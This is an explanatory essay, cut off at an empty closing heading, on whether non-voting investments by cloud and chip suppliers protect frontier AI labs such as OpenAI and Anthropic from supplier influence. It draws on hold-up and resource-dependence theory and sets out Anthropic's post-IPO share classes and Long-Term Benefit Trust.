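# Cloud-compute dependence and the independence of frontier AI labs: do non-voting investments protect it?

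## What frontier labs buy from cloud and chip companies, and what independence means

Frontier labs train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known labs outside the big technology groups are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both rent most of their compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models, from a handful of cloud and chip companies. Several of those suppliers own shares in the labs, and some sell competing models. The cloud companies' shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Observers disagree about whether that leaves Anthropic free to make its own decisions or whether it needs so much compute that it must defer to its suppliers anyway.

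### Why labs rent compute and book it years ahead

A lab needs compute first to train a model and then to serve it to customers. Training occupies a very large number of chips at once. The most capable systems take months to train and use a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Serving requires additional chips, and the number grows with sales because every user request takes some computation. According to Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

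The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and the largest nuclear power plants produce around five gigawatts. Belfield projected that a leading training run in 2030 would need a five-gigawatt data centre holding tens of millions of "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a standard NVIDIA chip of 2023, and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is at least two million H100-equivalents and tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt. The projection assumes that chips keep improving, since a real H100 draws about 700 watts before cooling and a gigawatt would therefore run fewer than 1.5 million of them.

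Belfield concluded in 2024 that no start-up could raise such sums, and that frontier training would fall to the technology giants and to labs in "compute partnerships" with them. The first conclusion is now out of date, since Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees in its initial public offering in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). But $26 billion of this came from seven chip and cloud companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC), and the compute spending that Forlini found in Anthropic's prospectus is more than four times the whole amount. Even after a record share sale, the lab could not pay that cost at once, and renting spreads it over many years.

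Capacity takes time to add, even with enough money. A data centre needs a grid connection, and high-voltage lines require permits, land, equipment and long construction (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). In West London, where data centres had helped to use up the local grid's capacity, some housing developers learned from 2022 onwards that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

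Suppliers have their own reason to want early promises. Marciniak points out that AI chips lose value fast as better generations arrive, and that some suit only particular software. A cloud company that builds for one large customer therefore wants to know that the customer will pay. Contracts usually handle this with a minimum commitment, also known as take-or-pay, in which the lab promises to pay a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has already signed up for capacity that will start between 2028 and 2031.

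So a lab has to guess its needs years in advance. It pays for idle chips if it guesses too high, and has to find capacity while its rivals are also buying if it guesses too low. In 2026, demand for Anthropic's coding and office tools took the company by surprise and it scrambled for new deals, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

### One company in several roles

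When OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, it said it needed "compute, distribution, and capital" to meet demand. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon invested $50 billion and signed a partnership at the same time, and NVIDIA invested $30 billion and agreed to provide compute. A company that both owns part of a lab and sells it compute is an investor-supplier. Labs and investor-suppliers often agree on the investment and the purchase together. For example, the funding history in *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

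Besides supplying and investing, the very large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also distribute Anthropic's models. Business customers buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company collects the payment, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales made up 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47 percent in 2025 and about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The same three companies also buy Anthropic's models to use themselves or build into products, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). They compete with Anthropic as well. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses Anthropic is trying to win as customers, and Amazon has its own Nova models.

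Some suppliers also lend to the labs. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept interest-bearing notes in place of rent, according to contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

These roles matter more when one company holds several of them. A distributor learns a lab's prices and a supplier learns how much compute the lab plans to use, both of which are valuable to a competitor. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or reduce. It also warned that they might put their own compute needs first, or those of other labs they have invested in (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own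 nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Companies write such warnings to cover whatever might go wrong, so while these are good evidence that the suppliers hold several roles, they are weak evidence that any supplier has abused them.

The table below shows the main suppliers and owners of the two labs in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main compute suppliers | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, NVIDIA | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom |
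| Cloud and chip companies that own shares | Microsoft (about 27%), Amazon (about 5%), NVIDIA | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), Microsoft, NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD, Micron, TSMC |
| Other holders | OpenAI Foundation (about 26%), SoftBank (about 13%), others | Founders, staff, financial investors, the public |
| Who chooses most of the board | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company |

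Anthropic's figures in the table come mostly from its own prospectus. OpenAI has not published one, and its figures come from scattered and weaker sources. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), a tally of signed compute contracts, lists Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon as OpenAI's suppliers. The stakes of Microsoft and the foundation come from *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) and may be out of date, because the investment announced in February 2026 would by itself shrink an earlier 27 percent holding to between 23 and 24 percent. Amazon's share comes from a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The share held by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, comes from its accounts, as reported in 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

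Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA each own shares in two labs that compete with each other. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets these stakes as hedges, because a technology company whose own models fall behind still profits from the lab that overtook it.

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI group and xAI (a SpaceX company, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026) belong to companies that own data centres, so they don't need an outside cloud provider for most of their work, although Meta also rents some capacity. But they answer to a parent company, which can change their budget, research or release plans without negotiating with anyone.

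### What independence means

Independence here means a lab's ability to decide five kinds of things for itself:

- What to train. A lab might postpone a training run on safety grounds although it is already paying for the chips.
- When and how to release a model. It might hold back a system that its cloud distributors are waiting to sell.
- Whom to sell to. OpenAI's partnership with Amazon put its business with a direct rival of Microsoft, its largest corporate shareholder.
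- How to organise itself. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which left the nonprofit foundation in control of the commercial company according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), was a decision of this kind.
- What to say in public. A lab might endorse a law that one of its suppliers is lobbying against.

Laws, customers and limited money constrain every lab, and a lab that trains a smaller model because chips are expensive has not lost its independence to anyone. Independence from a supplier depends on whether that supplier's wishes change what the lab does. A useful test is whether the lab would have decided differently if it could have bought the same compute, on the same terms, from a company with no interest in the decision. Outsiders can rarely get a clear answer from this test, but it separates a supplier's influence from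 the effect of the price of compute.

### Three routes of influence

Investors formally influence a company through votes and board seats. Shareholders with votes elect directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. Even a board observer, who attends meetings without voting, hears plans early. A non-voting stake is meant to prevent this formal influence while leaving the investor its share of the profits. Anthropic's suppliers hold a class of stock that has no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

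Contract terms can constrain a lab even when its investor has no vote. A minimum commitment can make it too expensive to leave a supplier, and an exclusivity clause can bar a lab from using or selling through another cloud. Under milestone financing, the investor releases money only when the lab meets stated targets. Google's further funding for Anthropic depends partly on revenue, and Amazon's depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes up. A slower release schedule could therefore reduce the lab's funding as well as its sales, even if no one at Google or Amazon had asked for a faster one. Outsiders can study these terms only in part, since Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets, capacity units and chip prices in the published agreements.

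Supplier influence is hardest to observe when the lab anticipates a supplier's objections. Managers who will need more chips next year may drop a plan that would annoy a supplier before anyone there hears of it, leaving no record in contracts or board minutes. An absence of open disputes is equally consistent with this kind of influence and with a partnership in which both sides want the same things.

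A lab can also move away from its suppliers because it worries about what they might do. Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases computing equipment in data centres that outside partners secure and manage. Forlini presents the programme as a way to depend less on competitors, while Anthropic also expects it to save money in the long run. If Forlini is right, concern about the hyperscalers has already redirected a large amount of spending, without any of them having to make a threat.

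### Three competing answers

Non-voting shares directly restrict only the first of these routes, not the other two. People who study the partnerships disagree about how much that matters, and their views fall into three groups.

One answer is that suppliers control the labs whatever the share terms, because compute is so scarce and so costly to replace that the company providing it doesn't need votes. Siegler comes close to this view, arguing that the technology companies have avoided controlling stakes only because control would attract scrutiny. If this answer is right, we would expect labs to give way on matters their suppliers care about, even when those suppliers have no vote or board seat.

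Others argue that share terms do protect a lab's independence. They say contracts can make a decision expensive, but only directors can make or reverse it, and an investor without votes cannot replace them. If so, among labs with a similar need for outside compute, those with non-voting investors should resist investor pressure more often than those whose investors can vote.

The remaining answer is that mutual dependence and having several suppliers protect a lab's independence. A supplier that would lose a lot of business has reason to be careful with the lab, and a lab that can buy elsewhere can refuse a supplier's demands. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. If this answer is right, a lab's freedom should depend on its alternatives and on how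 much of the supplier's business it provides, and whether the supplier holds voting shares should make little difference.

Anthropic's importance as a customer varies widely among its suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's supply contracts with each supplier's total revenue. The contracts equal 1.5 percent of revenue at Amazon, 2.1 percent at Microsoft and 4.1 percent at Google's parent Alphabet, but 39 percent at Broadcom and 63 percent at SpaceX. Amazon has more at stake than its contract revenue, however, because it values its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years.

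## What economic theory predicts about a supplier that is also an investor

Economists and sociologists studied companies that depend on a powerful supplier long before AI labs rented compute. Hold-up theory explains how a supplier can change the terms of a deal once its customer has made investments that are costly to abandon. Resource dependence theory also covers demands for things other than money, such as a say in the customer's plans. The theory of partial ownership covers companies that own part of a customer or competitor, and helps distinguish between what a supplier gains from its shares and what it gains from its votes.

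### Hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained hold-up with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 of running costs and $4,000 for the press. The only other publisher who could use the press at that site would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the rent to just above $3,500. The owner will accept, because no one else offers more. Economists call the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning the part of an asset's earnings that depends on one customer, who can therefore take it.

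The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper that cannot quickly find another press would lose a great deal by missing an edition, so the owner can invent a breakdown or a rise in maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues point out that such excuses are hard to disprove in court. Even an illegal threat to remove the press can work, since the newspaper loses money while it waits for a court to rule. This can happen even if many press owners competed for the contract, because the publisher becomes vulnerable only after it has committed to one of them.

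A lab becomes dependent on a supplier when its engineers tune their software for that supplier's chips and move their data into its cloud. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab pays 60 for a year's capacity and that rival suppliers also charge 60. Moving would cost the lab 25 in engineering time, lost performance and delayed sales. The supplier can then demand up to 85, because a lab that left would pay 60 to a rival and 25 for the move. If the lab already runs part of its work with a second supplier, moving the rest might cost only 5, and the limit falls to 65. The limit does not depend on votes, so a supplier with no shares in the lab could ask for as much as one with a large holding.

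The most the supplier could charge is 85, but the actual price may be lower because the supplier may need the lab too. If other customers would pay only 45 for the same data centre, the lab can threaten to leave, and any price between 45 and 85 is better for both sides than parting. Splitting the difference gives a price of 65. In a shortage, when other customers would pay 60, the same split gives 72.5.

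Protection against hold-up also costs money. Klein and colleagues expected companies to keep standby facilities that would not otherwise be worth having, and to avoid investments that tie them to one partner. A lab that maintains its software for two kinds of chip pays for this protection even if it never switches.

### What a contract leaves open

A contract that fixes the price for ten years prevents the simplest kind of hold-up if the lab can enforce it. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had still not ruled, and the customers who had settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised.

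No contract can cover every event. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that buyers and sellers behave opportunistically when their contract does not clearly divide a large gain between them. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built on this argument. In their account, the owner of an asset decides matters that the contract does not cover, a power they call a residual right of control. If a publisher wants an extra print run that the contract does not mention, a printer who owns the press can refuse, and so can obtain a larger share of the profit from the run. In their model, the two sides always reach an efficient bargain, but ownership changes how they divide the gain, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

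This reasoning applies separately to the cloud company's assets and the lab's. The cloud company owns the data centre, so it decides whatever the contract leaves open about the building and its chips, such as which customer gets the newest chips first, how fast to repair a fault, and whether to expand. The lab owns its models, and its board decides whatever the contract leaves open about training and releasing them. Grossman and Hart treat ownership and control as the same thing, which suits an ordinary company whose shareholders elect the board. Non-voting shares separate the two, so a supplier that holds them gains no residual rights over the lab's models. It still keeps all its rights over its own data centres.

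A minimum commitment makes the gaps in a contract more important. Suppose the lab in the example has promised to pay 60 whether or not it uses the capacity. If it leaves, it pays that 60, another 60 to a rival and 25 for the move, which is 85 more than staying would cost. Without the promise, leaving would cost only 25 more. So a long contract at a fixed price can protect the lab from a price rise while making it harder for the lab to resist the supplier's demands about anything else.

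The standard historical example of hold-up also involves a shareholding. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy almost all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body, and bought 60 percent of Fisher's shares. The exclusivity clause protected Fisher, which had to invest in machines for stamping metal bodies. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, capped it at what other carmakers paid, and sent disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed bodies then grew far faster than either side expected. General Motors came to think the price was too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. By 1924 General Motors was negotiating to buy the rest of the shares, and the companies merged in 1926.

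Klein and colleagues write that the Fisher brothers seem to have kept complete control of their company even though General Motors owned 60 percent of it. The investor in this case was the customer, whereas a cloud company that invests in a lab is the supplier. The economist Ronald Coase, whose work Klein and colleagues set out to extend, later disputed that Fisher had held General Motors up at all. But on either account, the size of General Motors' shareholding was a poor guide to who made the decisions.

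### Resource dependence

Sociologists reached a similar view of power without using prices. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relationship, not of a person. On this view, a supplier's power over a lab equals the lab's dependence on the supplier. That dependence rises with how much the lab wants what the supplier provides and falls if the lab can get it elsewhere.

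*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) applied this idea to companies and public bodies. It added that a provider's power depends on its discretion over who gets the resource, as Jaquette's lecture notes explain (*Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*). Every organisation needs electricity, but an electricity company has little power over its customers because it cannot simply refuse to supply them. A cloud company has much more freedom to choose which lab gets its next block of chips. Pfeffer and Salancik also held that needing an important resource causes no trouble while its supply is stable and ample, but organisations become vulnerable when they can no longer count on it.

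In Emerson's account, power can extend beyond the matter that created the dependence. A person who depends on someone for affection may give way to them on an unrelated matter, and by the same reasoning a lab that depends on a supplier for chips might give way on a release date or a public statement. There is some evidence of this outside AI. Gulati and Sytch (2007) describe a 1989 study by Mizruchi, which found that companies in industries that depended heavily on each other tended to behave alike in politics. Either pressure or shared interests could explain that pattern.

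By Emerson's definition, power becomes visible only when the stronger side demands something the weaker side would otherwise resist. He also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its own values until meeting the demand no longer hurts. A lab's managers might come to believe that a supplier's preferred release schedule was right all along, and would then sincerely deny that anyone had influenced them.

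Giving way can also bring further demands. Nienhüser's review of the field, *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008), explains Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning that outsiders judge their chances by what has worked before, so an organisation that complies once encourages others to try. The weaker side can instead reduce its need for the resource, find other sources or make itself more valuable to the supplier. For a lab, this could mean training more efficiently, renting from a second cloud or generating more of the supplier's revenue.

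Votes do matter in this theory because, according to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outsiders control an organisation mainly through the choice of its top executives. Non-voting shares stop a supplier from choosing the lab's directors, but they don't stop those directors from preferring a chief executive the supplier trusts.

#### One-sided and mutual dependence

Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, complained that resource dependence had become more of an "appealing metaphor" than a testable theory. They proposed separate measures for two things that earlier writers had conflated. Power imbalance is the difference between the two sides' dependence on each other, and mutual dependence is the sum. If a lab's dependence on a cloud company is 9 on an invented scale and the cloud company's dependence on the lab is 2,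 the power imbalance is 7 and the mutual dependence is 11. If the cloud company's dependence rises to 8, the imbalance falls to 1 and mutual dependence rises to 17.

Mutual dependence between American companies made them more likely to merge from 1985 to 2000, while an imbalance of power made them less likely to. A company with a strong advantage over its partner has little reason to give up that advantage by merging, even if the weaker partner wants to.

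Gulati and Sytch tested the same distinction on the purchasing relationships of two large American carmakers. The carmakers did better when they and their suppliers depended heavily on each other, partly because the companies worked together more and exchanged better information. A parts maker's advantage over the carmaker had no measurable effect on how well the carmaker did, which is evidence that a stronger supplier does not always exploit its customer. But this finding may not apply to AI labs, because car parts are a settled business and labs are buying chips in a market where demand has repeatedly exceeded supply. Gulati and Sytch also cite earlier research in which carmakers extracted profit from their weaker suppliers in hard times, so a calm relationship in good years may not last.

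Anthropic's suppliers fall at different points on this scale, since its contracts make up a far larger part of Broadcom's revenue than of Amazon's.

### Financial interest and control

An ordinary share gives its owner part of the company's profit (a financial interest) and a vote on who runs it (corporate control). Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, analysed the two separately because a financial interest changes the investor's incentives in its own business, while control lets the investor change what the other company does. A non-voting stake carries the financial interest but, at least formally, no control.

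A supplier's financial interest in a lab slightly weakens its reason to hold up the lab. Suppose the supplier in the invented example owns 14 percent of the lab, which is about what Amazon and Google each own of Anthropic. If it raises its price from 60 to 85, it collects an extra 25 and the lab's profit falls by the same amount. As a shareholder, the supplier bears 14 percent of that loss, or 3.5, so its net gain is 21.5, or 86 percent of the price increase.

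Ownership matters more when a demand destroys value as well as moving it from one company to the other. If the same demand brought the supplier 25 but cost the lab 200 by delaying a model, a supplier that owned 14 percent of the lab would bear 28 of the loss and end up 3 worse off. A supplier with no shares would still make the demand. More generally, a 14 percent owner profits from a demand only if the lab loses less than about seven times what the supplier gains. This calculation is the same whether or not the shares carry votes.

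At Amazon's own valuation of its Anthropic stake, a demand that reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Amazon about $24 billion, more than two years of the minimum payments Anthropic has promised it.

#### How a stake without votes can soften competition

The same financial interest can make a supplier compete less hard against the lab. Suppose a supplier that owns 14 percent of the lab also sells its own AI model, and it loses a customer who was worth 30 in profit. The customer has a 40 percent chance of going to the lab, where the sale is worth 50. The lab's expected gain is therefore 20, and the supplier's share of that is 2.8. Losing the customer costs the supplier 27.2 instead of 30.

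This can be enough to change a price. Suppose the supplier has ten such customers and is considering charging each of them 3.2 more, knowing that one will leave. The nine who stay would pay an extra 28.8 in total, which is less than the 30 it would lose, so without a stake the supplier leaves its price alone. With the stake, it recovers 2.8 and comes out 1.6 ahead, so it raises the price without casting a vote or getting anyone at the lab to agree.

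The effect is small in this example, and the supply contract could easily outweigh it. If serving the new customer required the lab to rent extra compute on which the supplier earned 10, the supplier's expected gain would rise by another 4, more than the shares bring in. But the supplier would gain nothing extra if the lab could serve the customer with capacity it had already promised to pay for.

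If the supplier also had influence over the lab, the lab would compete less hard too. Hunold and Schluetter model influence between suppliers and customers by assuming that the influenced company takes the investor's profits into account, as though it owned part of the investor. Their model allows for informal influence as well as control rights. So if a lab competed less hard with a supplier's products because it feared losing access to chips, the effect on their customers could be much the same as if the supplier had votes.

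Economists are less sure how large these effects are in practice. O'Brien and Waehrer (2018), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, reviewed research on investment funds that hold small stakes in competing companies and concluded that the effects on competition were not well established. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, wrote that it was still unsettled how ownership turns into control. A fund that owns a little of every airline is quite different from a cloud company that supplies a lab and competes with it. In both cases, though, economists can calculate the investor's financial interest fairly reliably, but not how much control a given stake brings.

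### Why a supplier might hold back

The main objection to these theories is that suppliers want to keep their customers. A cloud company that took advantage of a lab once could lose that lab's business for good and frighten other customers away. Klein and colleagues accepted much of this argument. They thought companies relied on the threat of lost business more than on courts, but said the threat works only if the profit the supplier expects from continuing is worth more than its one-off gain from cheating.

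Suppose, again with invented figures, that the supplier makes a profit of 10 a year from the lab and could gain 25 by holding it up once. At an interest rate of 10 percent, 10 a year forever is worth 100 today, so the supplier does better not to hold the lab up. If it expects the lab to leave in two years anyway, the remaining profit is worth only about 17, so it does better to hold the lab up and take the 25.

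In some research, stronger companies gain nothing from using their power. Piskorski and Casciaro argued that unequal power creates disputes about fairness, which make the two sides trade less. When both depend heavily on each other, the stronger one can end up with a larger share of a much smaller total and be worse off than an equal partner would be. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported this prediction. Gulati and Sytch describe a study of American furniture dealers in which powerful suppliers interfered much less with the profit margins and product lines of dealers they had a close relationship with.

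But reputation protects a lab only if other customers can tell that the supplier behaved badly, and a cloud company that gives a lab fewer chips in a shortage can truthfully say that everyone is short of chips. The same shortage weakens the lab's threat to leave, because the supplier can immediately sell the capacity to someone else. A supplier with its own models may also gain more from slowing a competitor down than from any change in price. And once both sides expect the relationship to end, the supplier has less future business to protect. Klein and colleagues thought a valuable brand could still restrain a company at that stage, since its other customers would remain.

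Reputation protects a lab in the same way whether or not its suppliers have votes. If reputation is the main reason suppliers behave well, that would support the view that mutual dependence keeps labs independent, and the share terms would explain less of that independence.

### Predictions to check

These theories lead to four predictions about labs and their investor-suppliers.

- Contract terms should follow each side's alternatives and not its voting rights. A lab that already uses a second supplier should get better prices and fewer restrictions than one that does not, whatever shares its suppliers hold. The prediction fails if labs with non-voting investors regularly get better terms than equally dependent labs whose investors can vote.
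- Labs should concede most when money or compute is scarce, and renegotiate when it is plentiful. A lab might accept exclusivity in a bad year and buy its way out after a successful share sale. Biotech companies, which have long sold rights to larger drug companies in return for research money, offer a test of this prediction with many more deals.
- Influence should usually take the form of conditions and caution, and seldom of orders. A supplier can tie its funding to a target or let the lab guess what would annoy it, and neither requires an open threat. Since a lack of orders proves little either way, the best evidence would be a lab that changed its behaviour soon after it became more or less dependent, when little else had changed.
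- Votes should matter most for decisions that no contract covers, above all who runs the lab. A supplier with votes could help to replace a chief executive who had refused its demands, while one without votes would have to make the refusal expensive and wait. If this is right, non-voting shares protect the people who make a lab's decisions but do little to lower the price of defying a supplier.

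## How Anthropic's share terms keep its suppliers from voting

If votes matter most for decisions that no contract covers, a lab's independence depends partly on who elects its directors. Anthropic had to disclose who elects its directors when it listed its shares on Nasdaq. It filed its registration statement, the document US companies must publish before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026, and amended it in November. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law therefore requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors decide how to strike that balance.

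### Five classes of shares

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has five classes of common stock. Only Class A and Class N carry a claim on profits, while Classes T, F and E exist to give votes to particular people. In the table, the "general vote" means the vote on matters Anthropic puts to its shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
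|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, with a combined limit of 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly "strategic business partners", including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
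| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds Class N shares, as its suppliers do. Anthropic put 846.8 million of these shares, about 5 percent of the company, into the fund, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

Founder LLC keeps its 50.1 percent of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast them, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders split theirs. The Class F share expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement shortly before the offering,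 according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

The Trust is older, and its original design let the trustees elect a gradually rising number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Class T has no expiry date. In late October 2026 the Trust had one empty seat and four trustees. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no formal part in choosing them, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

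The trustees influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

### Who decides what

#### Electing directors

Before the offering, Anthropic's board had seven seats. According to loops, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust was responsible for the other four seats. Amazon's preferred stock carried no votes, so it had no say in Razavi's election. One of the Trust's seats had been empty since May, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust therefore has a board majority only when it fills its seats.

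Since the offering, the Trust and Founder LLC together have been able to elect every director. Because the Trust alone can choose a majority, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some requirements for independent directors, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. The founders therefore have more influence over the board than their share of its seats suggests, and the suppliers have no seats.

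#### Approving a merger or changing the charter

Under Delaware law, the board and then shareholders with a majority of the votes must ordinarily approve a merger. A cloud company that wanted to buy Anthropic would therefore have to persuade a board on which the Trust chooses most directors, and then Founder LLC. Even a bidder that bought every Class A share on the market would have only 49.9 percent of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes.

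The Trust should also hear of such a deal early. According to loops, the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 required the company to notify the Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a majority of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to stop the deal. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, may be referring to this when it mentions the Trust's power to block important decisions.

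A change to the charter, the document that defines the share classes, ordinarily takes the same two steps. Founder LLC has enough votes to pass most changes the board proposes. Changes that affect one class of shares may also need that class's approval.

#### Overriding the Trust

It is harder to establish whether anyone can override the Trust. Its main power is to elect directors, so overriding it would mean removing those directors or taking away that power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company through Class F and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. He expects the Trust to take over once enough founders have left.

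Earlier documents only partly support this. According to loops, the September charter had no clause that let shareholders override the Trust. It allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. So loops inferred that any procedure for dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that also concluded that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

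Older versions of the charter set thresholds for changing the Trust's terms. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists these as 75 percent of voting power before November 2025 and 85 percent afterwards, each with an alternative route involving the founders' stock.

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its registration statement and created Class E as part of the offering. A joint override power for founders and employees would help explain why employees received a separate class of stock with votes but no claim on profits. But Anthropic does not mention an override in its summary of the share classes, and the September charter did not contain one, so Mowshowitz's reading is plausible but not established. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that Class T disappears or passes to someone not committed to its mission. According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to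 follow the provisions about its public benefit purpose in that case.

The suppliers are unlikely to gain from an override in either case. The old 75 percent test excluded non-voting preferred stock, and Class N holders now vote only where the law requires it. Suppliers with their own models also could not collect Class E votes by hiring Anthropic's staff because, according to Rijo, employees lose those shares if they join a competitor.

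### How much of the protection comes from Class N

While Class F exists, the founders would outvote the suppliers even if the suppliers' shares carried votes. In a November amendment, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company after the offering and Google 13.7 percent, as EconoTimes reported. Its later figures were 14.6 and 13.4 percent. If every Class N share gained a vote, Founder LLC would keep its 50.1 percent, and all the other shareholders would divide the remaining 49.9 percent. On the November projections, Amazon would have about 7.3 percent of the general vote and Google about 6.8 percent. The Trust would still elect most of the board.

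Keeping votes from the suppliers would matter much more if the founders could not agree, because the Class A holders would then decide the outcome. It would also matter after Class F expires, when Amazon and Google would together have about 28 percent of the general vote if their shares carried votes. That could swing a contested election, since many small shareholders never vote. Anthropic has prepared for that period by dividing its future board into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL, so that only about a third of the directors would face election each year.

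Non-voting terms mattered more before the offering, when Class F did not exist. Holders of voting preferred stock could elect a director, and a supplier with a large voting stake would have had a strong claim to influence that choice.

This makes it hard to judge from Anthropic's case whether non-voting stakes protect a lab. If Anthropic refuses a supplier's demand in 2027, the reason could be that the supplier has no votes, or that seven founders could have outvoted it anyway. Anthropic's behaviour before November 2026 is better evidence about non-voting shares, although the Trust could already appoint most of the board for much of that time.

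### What a holder without votes keeps

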